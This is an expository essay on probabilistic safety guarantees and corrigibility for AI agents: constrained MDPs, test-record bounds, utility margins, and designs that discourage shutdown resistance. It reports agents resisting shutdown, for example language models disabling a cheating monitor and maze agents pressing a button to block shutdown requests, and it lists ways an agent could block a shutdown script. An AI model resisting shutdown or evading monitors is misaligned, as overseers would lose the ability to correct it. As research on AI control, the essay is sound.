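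*Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) proves that deterministic optimal policies exist for a class of constrained problems in which no single next state has positive probability. In such problems, a continuous sensor reading could take the place of a coin flip. For example, a deterministic agent that was unsafe whenever the reading fell in the highest tenth of readings would still be unsafe a tenth of the time.

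A more helpful exception comes from applying the limit again at later points in the run. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proves that a deterministic policy can then do as well as any randomised one. The proof treats a randomised policy as a mixture of deterministic policies. If all of them stay within the limit, the best of them earns at least as much as the mixture. In the example, the unsafe policy breaks the limit as soon as the agent incurs its cost of 1, because the nine runs in ten in which the agent would have been safe no longer lower the expected cost.

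### Limiting the probability directly

Designers who care about rare, serious harm can put the limit on its probability. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, study requirements of the form

P(Σ γ^*t* *c*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) ≤ *d*) ≥ 1 − δ

Here *c*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) is the cost of the agent's action at step *t*, γ is a number below 1 that gives later costs less weight, and *d* is a limit on the total weighted cost of a run. The agent may exceed this limit in at most a fraction δ of runs.

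Limits on the probability of harm are harder to work with than limits on expected cost. A designer who knows how the environment behaves can handle an expected-cost limit with linear programming, a standard and fairly fast method. This method relies on any blend of two acceptable policies also being acceptable, which may not hold for a limit on probability.

For example, suppose an agent takes two steps and has a budget of 1. At each step it can take a risk that costs 1, ignoring the discount γ. It stays within budget if it takes the risk only at the first step, or only at the second. If it tosses a coin at each step instead, its expected cost is still 1, but it has a one-in-four chance of taking both risks and exceeding the budget. If it tosses one coin at the start to decide which step to take the risk at, it never exceeds the budget. An expected-cost limit of 1 allows all four policies.

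Lu and Yi's method keeps track of how much of the budget remains. For each state *s*, remaining budget *b* and time step *h*, it calculates the probability *q* that the agent will run out of budget:

*q*(*s*, *b*, *h*) = Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × *q*(*s*′, *b*′, *h* + 1)

The sum is over possible next states *s*′, and *b*′ is the budget left after action *a*. The calculation starts at the end of the run, where *q* is 1 if the agent has exceeded its budget and 0 otherwise, and works backwards. The learner has to estimate the transition probabilities from data, so it uses the worst values consistent with the data.

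The main guarantee contains two probabilities. With probability at least 1 − ζ over the training data, the learner finds a policy that exceeds its budget in at most a fraction δ of runs. If ζ = 0.05 and δ = 0.001, someone who trains an agent this way and runs it once faces a risk of up to about 5.1%, not 0.1%. This is because the training data might be misleading, and the agent could then exceed its budget in every run.

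The guarantee also has demanding assumptions. There must be finitely many states and actions, each action can lead to only a few next states, and the learner can sample any action in any state any number of times. A planning program must solve an optimisation problem that may be very hard. Some policy must also satisfy the limit with a margin ρ to spare, and the amount of data required includes a term proportional to 1/ρ². If δ is 0.001, ρ can't be more than 0.001, so this term is at least a million for each combination of state and action, before other factors. If no policy passes the tightened test, the algorithm doesn't return one, which is the right result for a safety test.

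A related requirement is that the agent avoid harmful states for the whole run. *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, and notes that a limit above zero also makes sense for systems that no policy can keep safe with certainty. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of limit to robots that must avoid collisions.

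Mestres and colleagues show that a suitable limit on expected cost can imply a limit on probability, but the two aren't equivalent. For example, if each step in an unsafe state has a cost of 1 and the agent's expected total cost is at most 0.01, Markov's inequality implies that the agent enters such a state in at most 1% of runs. But an agent that enters one in 1% of runs and stays there for 100 steps each time has an expected cost of 1, which is 100 times the cost limit, even though it still meets the 1% limit on probability.

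They also give a guarantee for the training period, while the agent's policy is still changing. If the initial policy is safe, then with probability at least 1 − *K*δ̄, every policy in the first *K* updates exceeds the limit by at most a small amount, where δ̄ is the allowed chance of a misleading sample at each update. With δ̄ = 0.0001, this probability is at least 0.9 over 1,000 updates, but over 10,000 updates the lower bound falls to zero and guarantees nothing. The possible excess depends on the bias in the algorithm's estimates and the number of runs per update, and designers can compensate by training with a stricter limit. Mestres and colleagues used the method to train a humanoid robot and a small drone, but they acknowledge that their practical version doesn't meet all the theorem's assumptions.

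None of this makes an agent keep its probability of harm below the maximum allowed. If harm is scored as either 0 or 1, limiting its probability to 0.1 is the same as limiting its expected value to 0.1, so the agent in the earlier example will still be unsafe in a tenth of its runs.

### What happens over many runs

If an agent does harm with probability *p* in each run and the runs are independent, the probability that it does harm at least once in *n* runs is

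1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.01 and 100 runs, this probability is about 63%. At rates like the 0.30 and 0.23 in the earlier version of Cullen and colleagues' study, it exceeds 50% within three choices.

Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August 2026 on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. If each of 30,000 agents got one shutdown request and resisted with probability 0.0001, independently of the others, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one resisted. Reducing that chance to 1% would require each agent's probability of resisting to be about one in three million.

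The numbers are larger still if we count decisions instead of agents. Mint reports that Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August, and that an automated monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in total. These blocks don't measure how often the agents tried to do something harmful, since a monitor can raise false alarms and miss harmful decisions. For a 95% chance of no harmful decisions in a billion independent ones, the probability of harm per decision would have to be below about one in 20 billion.

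Copies of the same model are unlikely to act independently, because they share weights, often have similar instructions, and may send each other messages. This dependence doesn't change the average number of agents that resist, but it can change how the number is distributed around that average. The table shows three possibilities for 30,000 agents that each resist with probability 0.0001.

| How the agents behave | Chance that any resist | Average number that resist | Typical number if any do |
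|---|---|---|---|
| Each independently | 95% | 3 | 3 |
| In 300 groups of 100, each group acting as one | 3% | 3 | 100 |
| All 30,000 alike | 0.01% | 3 | 30,000 |

Whether correlation is good or bad depends on the harm. If a single agent can do something irreversible, such as releasing a dangerous file, operators are better off when the agents all act alike, because any harm is then much less likely. Independent agents are better if operators can easily deal with a few resisting agents but not with thousands at once.

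The chance of any harm is at most *n* × *p*, however the runs are correlated. This bound is useful when *p* is very small, but for 30,000 agents with *p* = 0.0001 it is 3, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

Correlation also explains why the two probabilities in Lu and Yi's guarantee behave differently over many runs. Each run may bring a new risk δ, whereas the risk ζ comes from one set of training data that every copy shares. Running more copies doesn't increase the chance that the data were misleading, but if they were, all the copies have the same flaw.

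### What a clean test record supports

In Schlatter and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5 never resisted when the user's prompt told it to allow shutdown. That result can put an upper limit on the probability of resisting, but it can't show that the probability is zero.

If an agent resists shutdown with probability *p* in each independent trial, its chance of never resisting in 300 trials is (1 − *p*)^300. This chance is about 4.9% when *p* is 1%, and lower when *p* is higher, so 300 trials without resistance give a 95% upper limit on *p* of about 1%. In general, *n* trials without resistance give a 95% upper limit of about 3/*n*. If the agent resists once in 300 trials, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

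The 95% describes the test, not the probability that the agent is this safe. To calculate that probability, we would also need an estimate, made before the test, of how likely the agent was to be unsafe.

A 1% limit on the chance of resistance per run is weak protection in regular use. An agent that resists 1% of the time has a 63% chance of resisting at least once in its next 100 runs, and 300 clean trials only barely rule out such an agent at the 95% confidence level. To limit the chance of any resistance in deployment to 1%, with 95% confidence, testers need about 300 clean trials for every planned run. That is 30,000 trials for 100 runs and 9 million for 30,000 runs.

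These calculations assume that the trials are independent. If a tester gives a model the same prompt 300 times and always takes its most likely answer, the 300 trials carry no more information than one. The trials must also cover the situations in which the agent will work. In the example with ten kinds of shutdown request, the agent would pass every trial if the test left out the kind it always resists.

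If Allow and Resist are equally good for the agent, its reward doesn't depend on its probability of resisting. More training on an unrelated task could therefore raise that probability from one in a million to one in two without reducing the agent's reward. Earlier test results would then be worthless, even though the agent's incentives hadn't changed.

### Carrying a bound over to a new setting

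An agent's environment will change even if the agent doesn't. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, ask whether an agent that shuts down in one setting will also shut down in a slightly different one. They model shutdown as a set of safe states that the agent can't leave once it enters, and study two kinds of agent.

One is an agent with a fixed policy, such as a language model. Its states are embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent the model's input inside the network, along with facts about the world that the model can't see. Let *S* be the probability that the agent eventually reaches a safe state. Gunter and colleagues prove that if the setting changes by a small enough amount Δ, then

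fall in *S* < *B* × Δ

*B* = 1/(1 − λ) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ)) × (number of safe states)

The number λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities between states from which the agent can still reach shutdown but hasn't yet. The agent takes roughly 1/(1 − λ) steps to shut down.

With one safe state and λ = 0.9, shutdown takes about ten steps and *B* = 10 × 11 = 110. If Δ is 0.0001 and this is small enough for the theorem to apply, the probability of shutdown falls by less than 0.011, for example from 99.9% to no lower than 98.8%. If shutdown takes about a hundred steps, *B* is 10,100 and the bound for the same Δ is 1.01, which is uninformative because a probability can't fall by more than 1.

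The change Δ can itself be large even if each part of the setting changes very little:

Δ = ½ × (number of states) × *b* × (total distance the states move) + (total change in transition probabilities)

where *b* is a bound on how fast the policy's action probabilities change as its input changes. With 1,000 states and *b* = 1, moving every state by a millionth gives Δ = ½ × 1,000 × 0.001 = 0.5. Multiplied by 110, this is again useless as a bound. A language model has vastly more states than that.

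The theorem assumes a finite number of states, a fixed policy whose action probabilities change smoothly with its input, and the same distribution of starting states. It covers some range of small changes, but gives no general figure for its size. The perfect maximiser in the Allow/Resist example doesn't satisfy the smoothness assumption, because its probability of resisting jumps from 1 to 0 as *c* passes 10. A neural network does satisfy it, but if its behaviour changes sharply near a tie, *b* will be large and the bound weak.

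Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the changes their theorems allow may be too small to matter in practice, and that the problem gets worse as models become more capable. A more capable model can better tell a test from real use, so its embeddings in the two settings will be further apart, though developers can measure that distance.

The bound also concerns whether the agent *ever* shuts down, however late. An agent counts as safe even if it resists for a month before shutting down. It also counts as safe if it has a one in a million chance of shutting down at each step, because it is certain to do so eventually, after a million steps on average. An operator who needs the agent to shut down today would have to define the safe states more narrowly, for instance as those in which the agent shut down within five minutes, an option Gunter and colleagues suggest.

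The other result concerns agents that are close to optimal for a known reward. Suppose that every policy within ε of the best possible value reaches shutdown within *N* steps on average. In a similar enough setting, every policy within ε/2 of the best will reach it within *N* + 1 steps on average. Because this covers every nearly optimal policy, it holds however the agent breaks ties. But an agent that is indifferent between allowing shutdown and resisting it forever doesn't meet the starting condition, since resisting forever is one of its optimal policies. The theorem applies only if shutdown is better for the agent by at least ε.

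The result also requires that no other state be too similar to shutdown. Gunter and colleagues construct a setting in which the agent can "play dead" by entering a state that gives almost the same reward as shutdown but that it has a tiny chance of escaping at each step. No nearly optimal agent ever shuts down in this setting, even though the setting can be as close as we like, by their measure, to one in which every nearly optimal agent does.

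## Ways to rule out the harmful option

If a guarantee requires allowing shutdown to be strictly better for the agent than resisting, designers can try to meet that condition by penalising resistance, ranking safety above the task, rewarding the agent for accepting correction, or removing its means of resisting.

### A cost for resisting

Suppose resisting is worse for the agent than allowing shutdown by a margin ε, so that EU(Allow) − EU(Resist) = ε. A perfect maximiser then never resists, even if ε is a billionth. Many trained agents are closer to a softmax rule, which gives each option a probability proportional to e^(β × utility). The number β measures how sharply the agent favours better options. With two options, the probability of resisting is

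1/(1 + e^(βε))

In the wire example, the agent with an entropy bonus follows this rule with β = 1/τ = 10. It has a 47.5% chance of resisting when the margin is 0.01 and about a 0.005% chance when the margin is 1.

A designer who wants the probability to be at most δ can turn the formula round:

ε ≥ (1/β) × ln((1 − δ)/δ)

With β = 10, a margin of 0.69 gives a one in a thousand probability of choosing the harmful option, and a margin of 1.38 gives one in a million. Each further tenfold reduction requires only about 0.23 more margin, so once the margin is large compared with 1/β, a fairly small proportional increase makes the harmful option much less likely.

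But the designer has to know β and how many ways of resisting the agent has. If β is 5 instead of 10, a margin of 1 leaves about a 1 in 150 chance that the agent resists, instead of 1 in 22,000. If β is 10 but there are a thousand ways to resist, each 1 worse than allowing shutdown, the agent resists about 4.3% of the time.

The source of the margin also matters. If it comes from the resources that resisting uses up, as in ReSIC, nobody sets it, and it may be tiny. Designers can set it themselves by rewarding shutdown, but then the agent has a motive to provoke a shutdown. A penalty for resisting avoids this. In the Allow/Resist example with *c* = 10, a penalty of 1 lowers Resist from 10 to 9, while Allow and finishing the job undisturbed are both still worth 10. But if the penalty doesn't cover stopping the request from arriving, that is worth 10 too, so the agent is still indifferent between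 blocking a request and letting people make one.

The agent acts on its estimates of these values, which may be wrong. If each estimate can be off by up to η, the estimated margin can be as low as ε − 2η, so the agent is certain to rate allowing shutdown higher only if ε is greater than 2η. With ε = 0.01 and η = 0.02, it might rate resisting as 0.03 better than allowing shutdown. A perfect maximiser would then resist every time, while an agent that tossed a coin would resist only half the time.

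Errors matter more when the agent has many options, because it picks the one it overrates most. Suppose the true margin is 0.5, the agent's estimate for Allow is accurate, and its estimates for ways of resisting have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. A single way of resisting will look better than allowing shutdown 0.6% of the time. With a thousand ways of resisting, at least one will look better 99.8% of the time.

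### Putting safety before the task

Designers could instead make the margin so large that nothing the task offers can outweigh it. The computer scientist Aran Nayebi does this in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, using a version of the off-switch game. As before, the assistant can act at once, wait for the human's decision or switch itself off, but here it can also send her a message. Five utilities score what happens, in order of priority:

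1. Deference: +1 for waiting, and −1 for acting at once or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: a penalty for changing the estimated probability that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything the assistant says is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Caution: a penalty for changing the expected value of a range of other measures, which stands in for irreversible side effects.
5. The task: a value between −*B* and *B*.

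Nayebi calls the combination lexicographic, which means that a lower priority counts only if the options are equal on every higher one. But the assistant adds the five scores together, using weights α₁ to α₅ far enough apart to have the same effect. For example, if *B* = 1 and the caution penalty is always 0 or −1, weights of 12, 8, 6, 4 and 1 satisfy the conditions.

With these weights, if the assistant waits, its lowest possible score is 12 − 6 − 4 − 1 = 1, which it gets if it also lies, has the maximum side effects and gets the worst task result. If it doesn't wait, its highest possible score is −12 + 6 + 1 = −5. Waiting therefore always scores at least 6 more. If a policy gives any probability to not waiting, moving that probability to waiting improves it, so every optimal policy waits. Nayebi applies the same argument to replacing lies with true statements, and to replacing messages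 that have side effects with messages that don't.

An optimal policy therefore has zero probability of failing to wait, lying or causing avoidable side effects. The task decides between options that are equal on the first four utilities. Among true messages with no side effects, the assistant sends the one that leads to the best task result, given how the human is likely to respond. It may therefore tell her only the facts that make her likely to approve. Nayebi replies that the caution penalty blocks true but misleading statements that lead to irreversible outcomes. The penalty would still allow misleading statements whose results people can undo.

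The drawback of this guarantee is that the assistant asks permission for everything. The model has no penalty for waiting, but a real operator would have to answer thousands of requests and might start approving them without reading them. Nayebi gives an example of an assistant that meets all the one-round requirements and still does harm. The human approves its action every time, even though the action is worth −2 to her and shutdown is worth −1.

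### What survives learning and planning errors

A trained assistant will have learned the utilities imperfectly and will not find the best policy. Nayebi measures the model error by the largest gap, in any possible history, between the learned total utility and the true one. The control error is how far the assistant's expected utility falls short of the best possible. If *E* is the control error plus four times the model error, then in one round

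P(failure) ≤ *E* × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)

where a failure is not waiting, lying or causing avoidable side effects, and the Δs are the margins against each. With the example weights, the margins are 6, 6 and 2, so the bound is about 0.83*E*. If the control error is 0.002 and the model error is 0.0005, *E* is 0.004 and the assistant fails at most 0.33% of the time.

This bound follows from the margins. An assistant that fails to wait with probability *P* loses at least 6*P* in expected utility. If its errors can lower its expected utility by at most *E*, then *P* is at most *E*/6. In a tie the margin is zero, so the argument gives no bound.

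According to the abstract, the guarantee holds when each utility is learned to a given mean-squared error, but the theorem needs a limit on the worst error. Suppose the learned utility is wrong by 10 on one history in a million and correct on the rest. Its mean-squared error is only 0.0001, but its worst error is 10, which makes the bound useless. An assistant that maximises the learned utility would also have a reason to seek out histories that it overrates.

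The results for many rounds are much weaker. Let γ be the weight of a reward one round later relative to a reward now. Each margin must exceed the most that the assistant's choice now could change its future rewards:

Δ > 2*M*γ/(1 − γ)

where *M* is the largest reward, positive or negative, possible in one round. Two rewards in the same round can't differ by more than 2*M*, so the condition fails whenever γ is at least one half. Nayebi acknowledges that larger weights can't fix this and suggests clipping the rewards, which means capping their size. But if the cap applies to every round alike, it limits the margins too, and the condition still fails. The required order of the weights makes the condition stricter still. Δ₃ is less than α₄, while *M* is more than 4.5 times α₄, so γ has to be below 0.1. Such an assistant hardly looks beyond the next round.

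Even then, the bound grows quickly with the number of rounds. A failure in a later round costs the assistant less by its present reckoning, so an assistant that is almost optimal overall can still fail often later on. Over *T* rounds, the bound for the first round is multiplied by

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(*T* − 1)

With γ = 0.05, this factor is 421 for three rounds and 168,421 for five. A bound of 0.1% in the first round therefore becomes about 42% over three rounds, and over five it exceeds 100% and is no longer useful.

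Some of Nayebi's results limit a probability, and others limit an expected value.

| Setting | What the result limits | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| One round, no errors | Failures by any optimal policy | Probability of zero |
| One round, with errors | Failures | Probability |
| One round, with errors and a vigilant human | How bad the task result is for her | Expected value |
| Many rounds, with errors | Any failure in any round | Probability |
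| Many rounds without a failure | Gradual loss of human control | Probability |
| Many rounds, with errors and a vigilant human | Her benefit compared with immediate shutdown | Expected value |

The limit on gradual loss of control is weak. On Nayebi's scale from 0 to 1, the probability that the loss ever exceeds 0.9 is at most 96% over ten rounds and 99.6% over a hundred. The last result in the table is weaker still. It guarantees a benefit only if every safe round has the highest possible task value and the assistant makes no errors. In the version published in 2026, Nayebi acknowledges that the framework isn't a ready-made solution for current language models.

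### When no finite margin is enough

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon argue that a finite margin may not be enough. They assume that a person's preferences about shutdown and about the task are independent, so the robot can value an option by adding a score for shutdown to a score for the task. They prove that the shutdown score must depend on what the person has asked for if the robot is to avoid both blocking a shutdown she wants and causing one she doesn't want. The robot then gets a bonus for doing as she asks, and the bonus has to exceed anything it could gain on the task by disobeying.

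If a task is worth between 0 and 10, a bonus of 15 for obedience is enough when one task is at stake. But if blocking shutdown would let the robot complete two tasks, it could gain 20. With *k* tasks, the bonus has to exceed 10*k*, and there may be no limit on *k*. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because every obedient option would then have the same infinite value and the robot couldn't choose good work over bad.

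Benavoli and colleagues instead give each option separate scores for obedience and for the task. The robot compares obedience first and considers the task only if the options are equally obedient. Such preferences are non-Archimedean, meaning that no gain on the task, however large, can make up for a loss of obedience. When the human has asked for shutdown, blocking it is always worse than complying, so the two options can never tie.

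The word "requires" in their title is too strong if the total value of the robot's tasks has a limit. Suppose the robot can complete one task per step, each worth at most 10, and gives each step 0.99 times the weight of the one before. Its future tasks are then worth at most 10/(1 − 0.99) = 1,000 in total, so any bonus above 1,000 is enough.

Ranking obedience first also doesn't determine how reliably a noisy agent obeys. Benavoli and colleagues point out that the obedience score can be 0 for disobeying and any positive number for obeying, since only the order matters. For a softmax agent, that number is the margin between obeying and disobeying, so with β = 10 and a score of 0.01 for obeying, the agent would disobey nearly half the time. Its designer therefore needs a large enough margin as well as the right order.

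Strict priority is awkward when safety is a matter of degree. In one of their examples, a robot that ranks "do not kill" above everything else may refuse to drive to get coffee, because any drive could kill someone. They think a shutdown instruction is clear enough to avoid most of this problem. But the problem would return if the top priority were to keep the off switch as reliable as possible, since the smallest improvement in reliability would then outweigh any amount of useful work.

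A similar problem affects Nayebi's finite weights. The weight on caution must be more than 2*B*/|*c*| times the weight on the task, where *c* is the smallest nonzero penalty. If *B* = 1 and the smallest penalty is −0.001, the weight on caution must be more than 2,000 times the weight on the task. The version published in 2026 suggests either rounding every penalty up to a fixed minimum size or ignoring side effects below some threshold, but the second option leaves the agent free to cause those side effects.

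Benavoli and colleagues also warn that a robot may not learn such preferences from examples of human choices. If the examples don't record whether the person wanted a shutdown, the robot will learn to prefer whichever option was more common. They suggest building in the priority on obedience and letting the robot learn only the task. They allow for human error only in preferences about the task. An error about the instruction itself would be more serious, because a robot that mistakes one "stop" in a thousand for "carry on" will keep running in that case and give this priority over everything else.

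### Rewarding the agent for accepting correction

Rubi Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* changes the agent's goal so that accepting a correction is better than refusing it. In his example, an agent in a maze has to cross a tile on the way to its target, and the tile may trigger a shutdown request. If the agent can refuse requests, it goes straight to the target and refuses. If designers ban or penalise refusal, it makes a detour to press a button that disables the requests. If they reward it for shutting down, it waits around to trigger a request.

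The transformation works as follows:

1. Give the agent a free way to refuse updates, so that every move comes in two versions, "refuse" and "accept". (An update is any change to the agent's goal, including shutdown.)
2. Predict how well each move would serve the original goal if the agent refused all updates.
3. Reward the agent with this prediction, whichever version it chooses, and add a fixed bonus δ for "accept".
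4. Make the agent care only about its reward for the current move, and give it the reward before it carries out the move.

The last step removes the motive to survive in order to collect later rewards. For example, suppose going straight is worth 10 under the original goal if the agent refuses shutdown and 4 if it accepts, while pressing the button first is worth 9 either way. With a bonus of 1, the values become:

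| Move | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight, accept | 4 | 11 |
| Press the button first, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept | 9 | 10 |

The agent now goes straight and accepts shutdown. It has no motive to provoke a request, because it gets the bonus whether or not a request arrives. Designers can also make the bonus large without distorting the agent's work, since the agent can earn it with any move. Any error in the prediction for going straight is the same whether the agent accepts or refuses, so accepting still earns exactly δ more than refusing.

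Accepting an update is therefore strictly better than refusing it, but leaving the button alone is strictly better than pressing it only if pressing it reduces the agent's reward. Hudson acknowledges in a footnote that the transformation doesn't strictly discourage preventing updates when doing so loses the agent no reward, and he advises designers to make disruption reduce the reward at least slightly. If the button were on the direct path and took no time to press, pressing it and leaving it alone would both be worth 11. The agent might then press it half the time, and although it would still be willing to accept updates, no requests would arrive. A softmax agent with β = 10 would still press it nearly half the time if the detour reduced its reward by 0.01. A larger bonus wouldn't help, because the agent earns it either way. If pressing the button also helped with the task, the transformed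 agent would prefer to press it.

Hudson's formal definition of corrigibility is itself a no-incentive condition. A goal is corrigible if making the agent certain that its goal will survive any update doesn't change which moves could be optimal. Only the bonus rules out refusal. Without it, accepting and refusing would tie, and the same proof would still show that the goal is corrigible.

One drawback is that the agent plans as though nobody will stop it. A kitchen robot with a transformed goal would pick up a pan of boiling oil even if its owner were about to switch it off, and would then shut down without resistance halfway across the room.

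Hudson trained 64 agents with each of several methods, in a maze where the tile sent a shutdown request 90% of the time. With the transformation, 89% of the agents shut down and none refused, though 3% pressed the button that disabled the requests. With ordinary training, 78% refused. He tested the agents by always taking their most likely action, so these figures don't measure how often an agent would resist if it sampled its actions.

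He also tried the idea on three language models, using only a prompt. The models had to pass coding tests by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed the cheating. When their goal was to pass without getting caught, they disabled the monitor in 73% of cases. When the prompt described the transformed goal, they did so in 1% of cases, though one model, Kimi-K2.5, did so in about 3%. But that prompt told them to act as though they would disable the monitor "but without actually disabling the monitor", so the result may only show that they followed an instruction.

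### Removing the option

An agent with no way to resist has zero probability of resisting, whatever its preferences and however it chooses. Designers who remove the option therefore don't need a margin, an estimate of β or a rule for ties. But they do need to remove every way of resisting, because an agent that can't use one may use another. In Hudson's maze, 62.5% of the agents that could not refuse shutdown pressed the button instead. The figure was 80% in a version of the maze where a second shutdown tile was already switched off.

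An incomplete list of the ways to resist shutdown can be almost useless. Suppose an agent prefers resisting to allowing shutdown and has a thousand ways to do it. If the designers remove 999 of them, it will use the one that is left. If the agent instead has no preference and picks with equal probability among allowing shutdown and the thousand ways of resisting, removing 999 of them lowers its chance of resisting from 99.9% to 50%, and removing the last one lowers it to zero.

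Hudson points out that designers could deal with both refusal and the button in his maze, but that in realistic settings there may be too many ways to prevent a request for anyone to list, and an AI might notice some that people have missed. He therefore prefers to discourage all such actions through something they have in common, which in his scheme is that the agent must give something up to take them. The scheme doesn't discourage actions that require no sacrifice, so designers still have to find those.

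Removing options also makes the agent less useful. Blocking an agent from editing files keeps it from disabling a shutdown script that way, but also keeps it from writing software. If designers block only access to the script, they have to think of every other way the agent could stop it from running, such as changing the system clock, filling the disk or persuading a colleague to delete the script.

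Several independent ways to shut the agent down make a complete list less important, since the agent has to block them all. They can also make resisting worse for the agent. Suppose disabling a switch lowers the agent's utility by 0.1, β is 10, and the agent decides about each switch separately. It has a 27% chance of disabling any one switch but only a 2% chance of disabling all three. As with the shared power line in the factory example, this benefit disappears if a single administrator command disables all three switches and lowers the agent's utility by the same 0.1. The designers have to find that command before the agent does. They also have to make sure each way of stopping the agent leaves things in a safe state. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of an aeroplane's autopilot, which people can safely switch off because a qualified pilot is on board.

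The other repairs also require someone to distinguish resistance from ordinary work. A penalty applies only to actions that the designers recognise as resistance. Nayebi's first utility works because the model labels each move as waiting, acting or switching off. In the published version, he also suggests extra measures for the caution penalty, including one that registers any change to the assistant's own values. Hudson's extension to agents that build other agents assumes a known list of actions that would create an uncorrectable agent, and he leaves a full definition of such actions to later work.

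No program could complete these lists for every case, because no algorithm can determine, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever do something forbidden. Nayebi proves this by constructing an agent that does the forbidden thing exactly when some other program halts, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a program halts. The question is easier over a limited number of steps, and for that case Nayebi proposes a test that runs the agent many times and adds noise to each result for privacy. The agent passes as safe if the average rate of forbidden behaviour is below a quarter. This works for an agent that either always or never does the forbidden thing within those steps. But an agent that does it at random in one run out of ten would usually pass, even though Nayebi's definition of safe requires a probability of zero.
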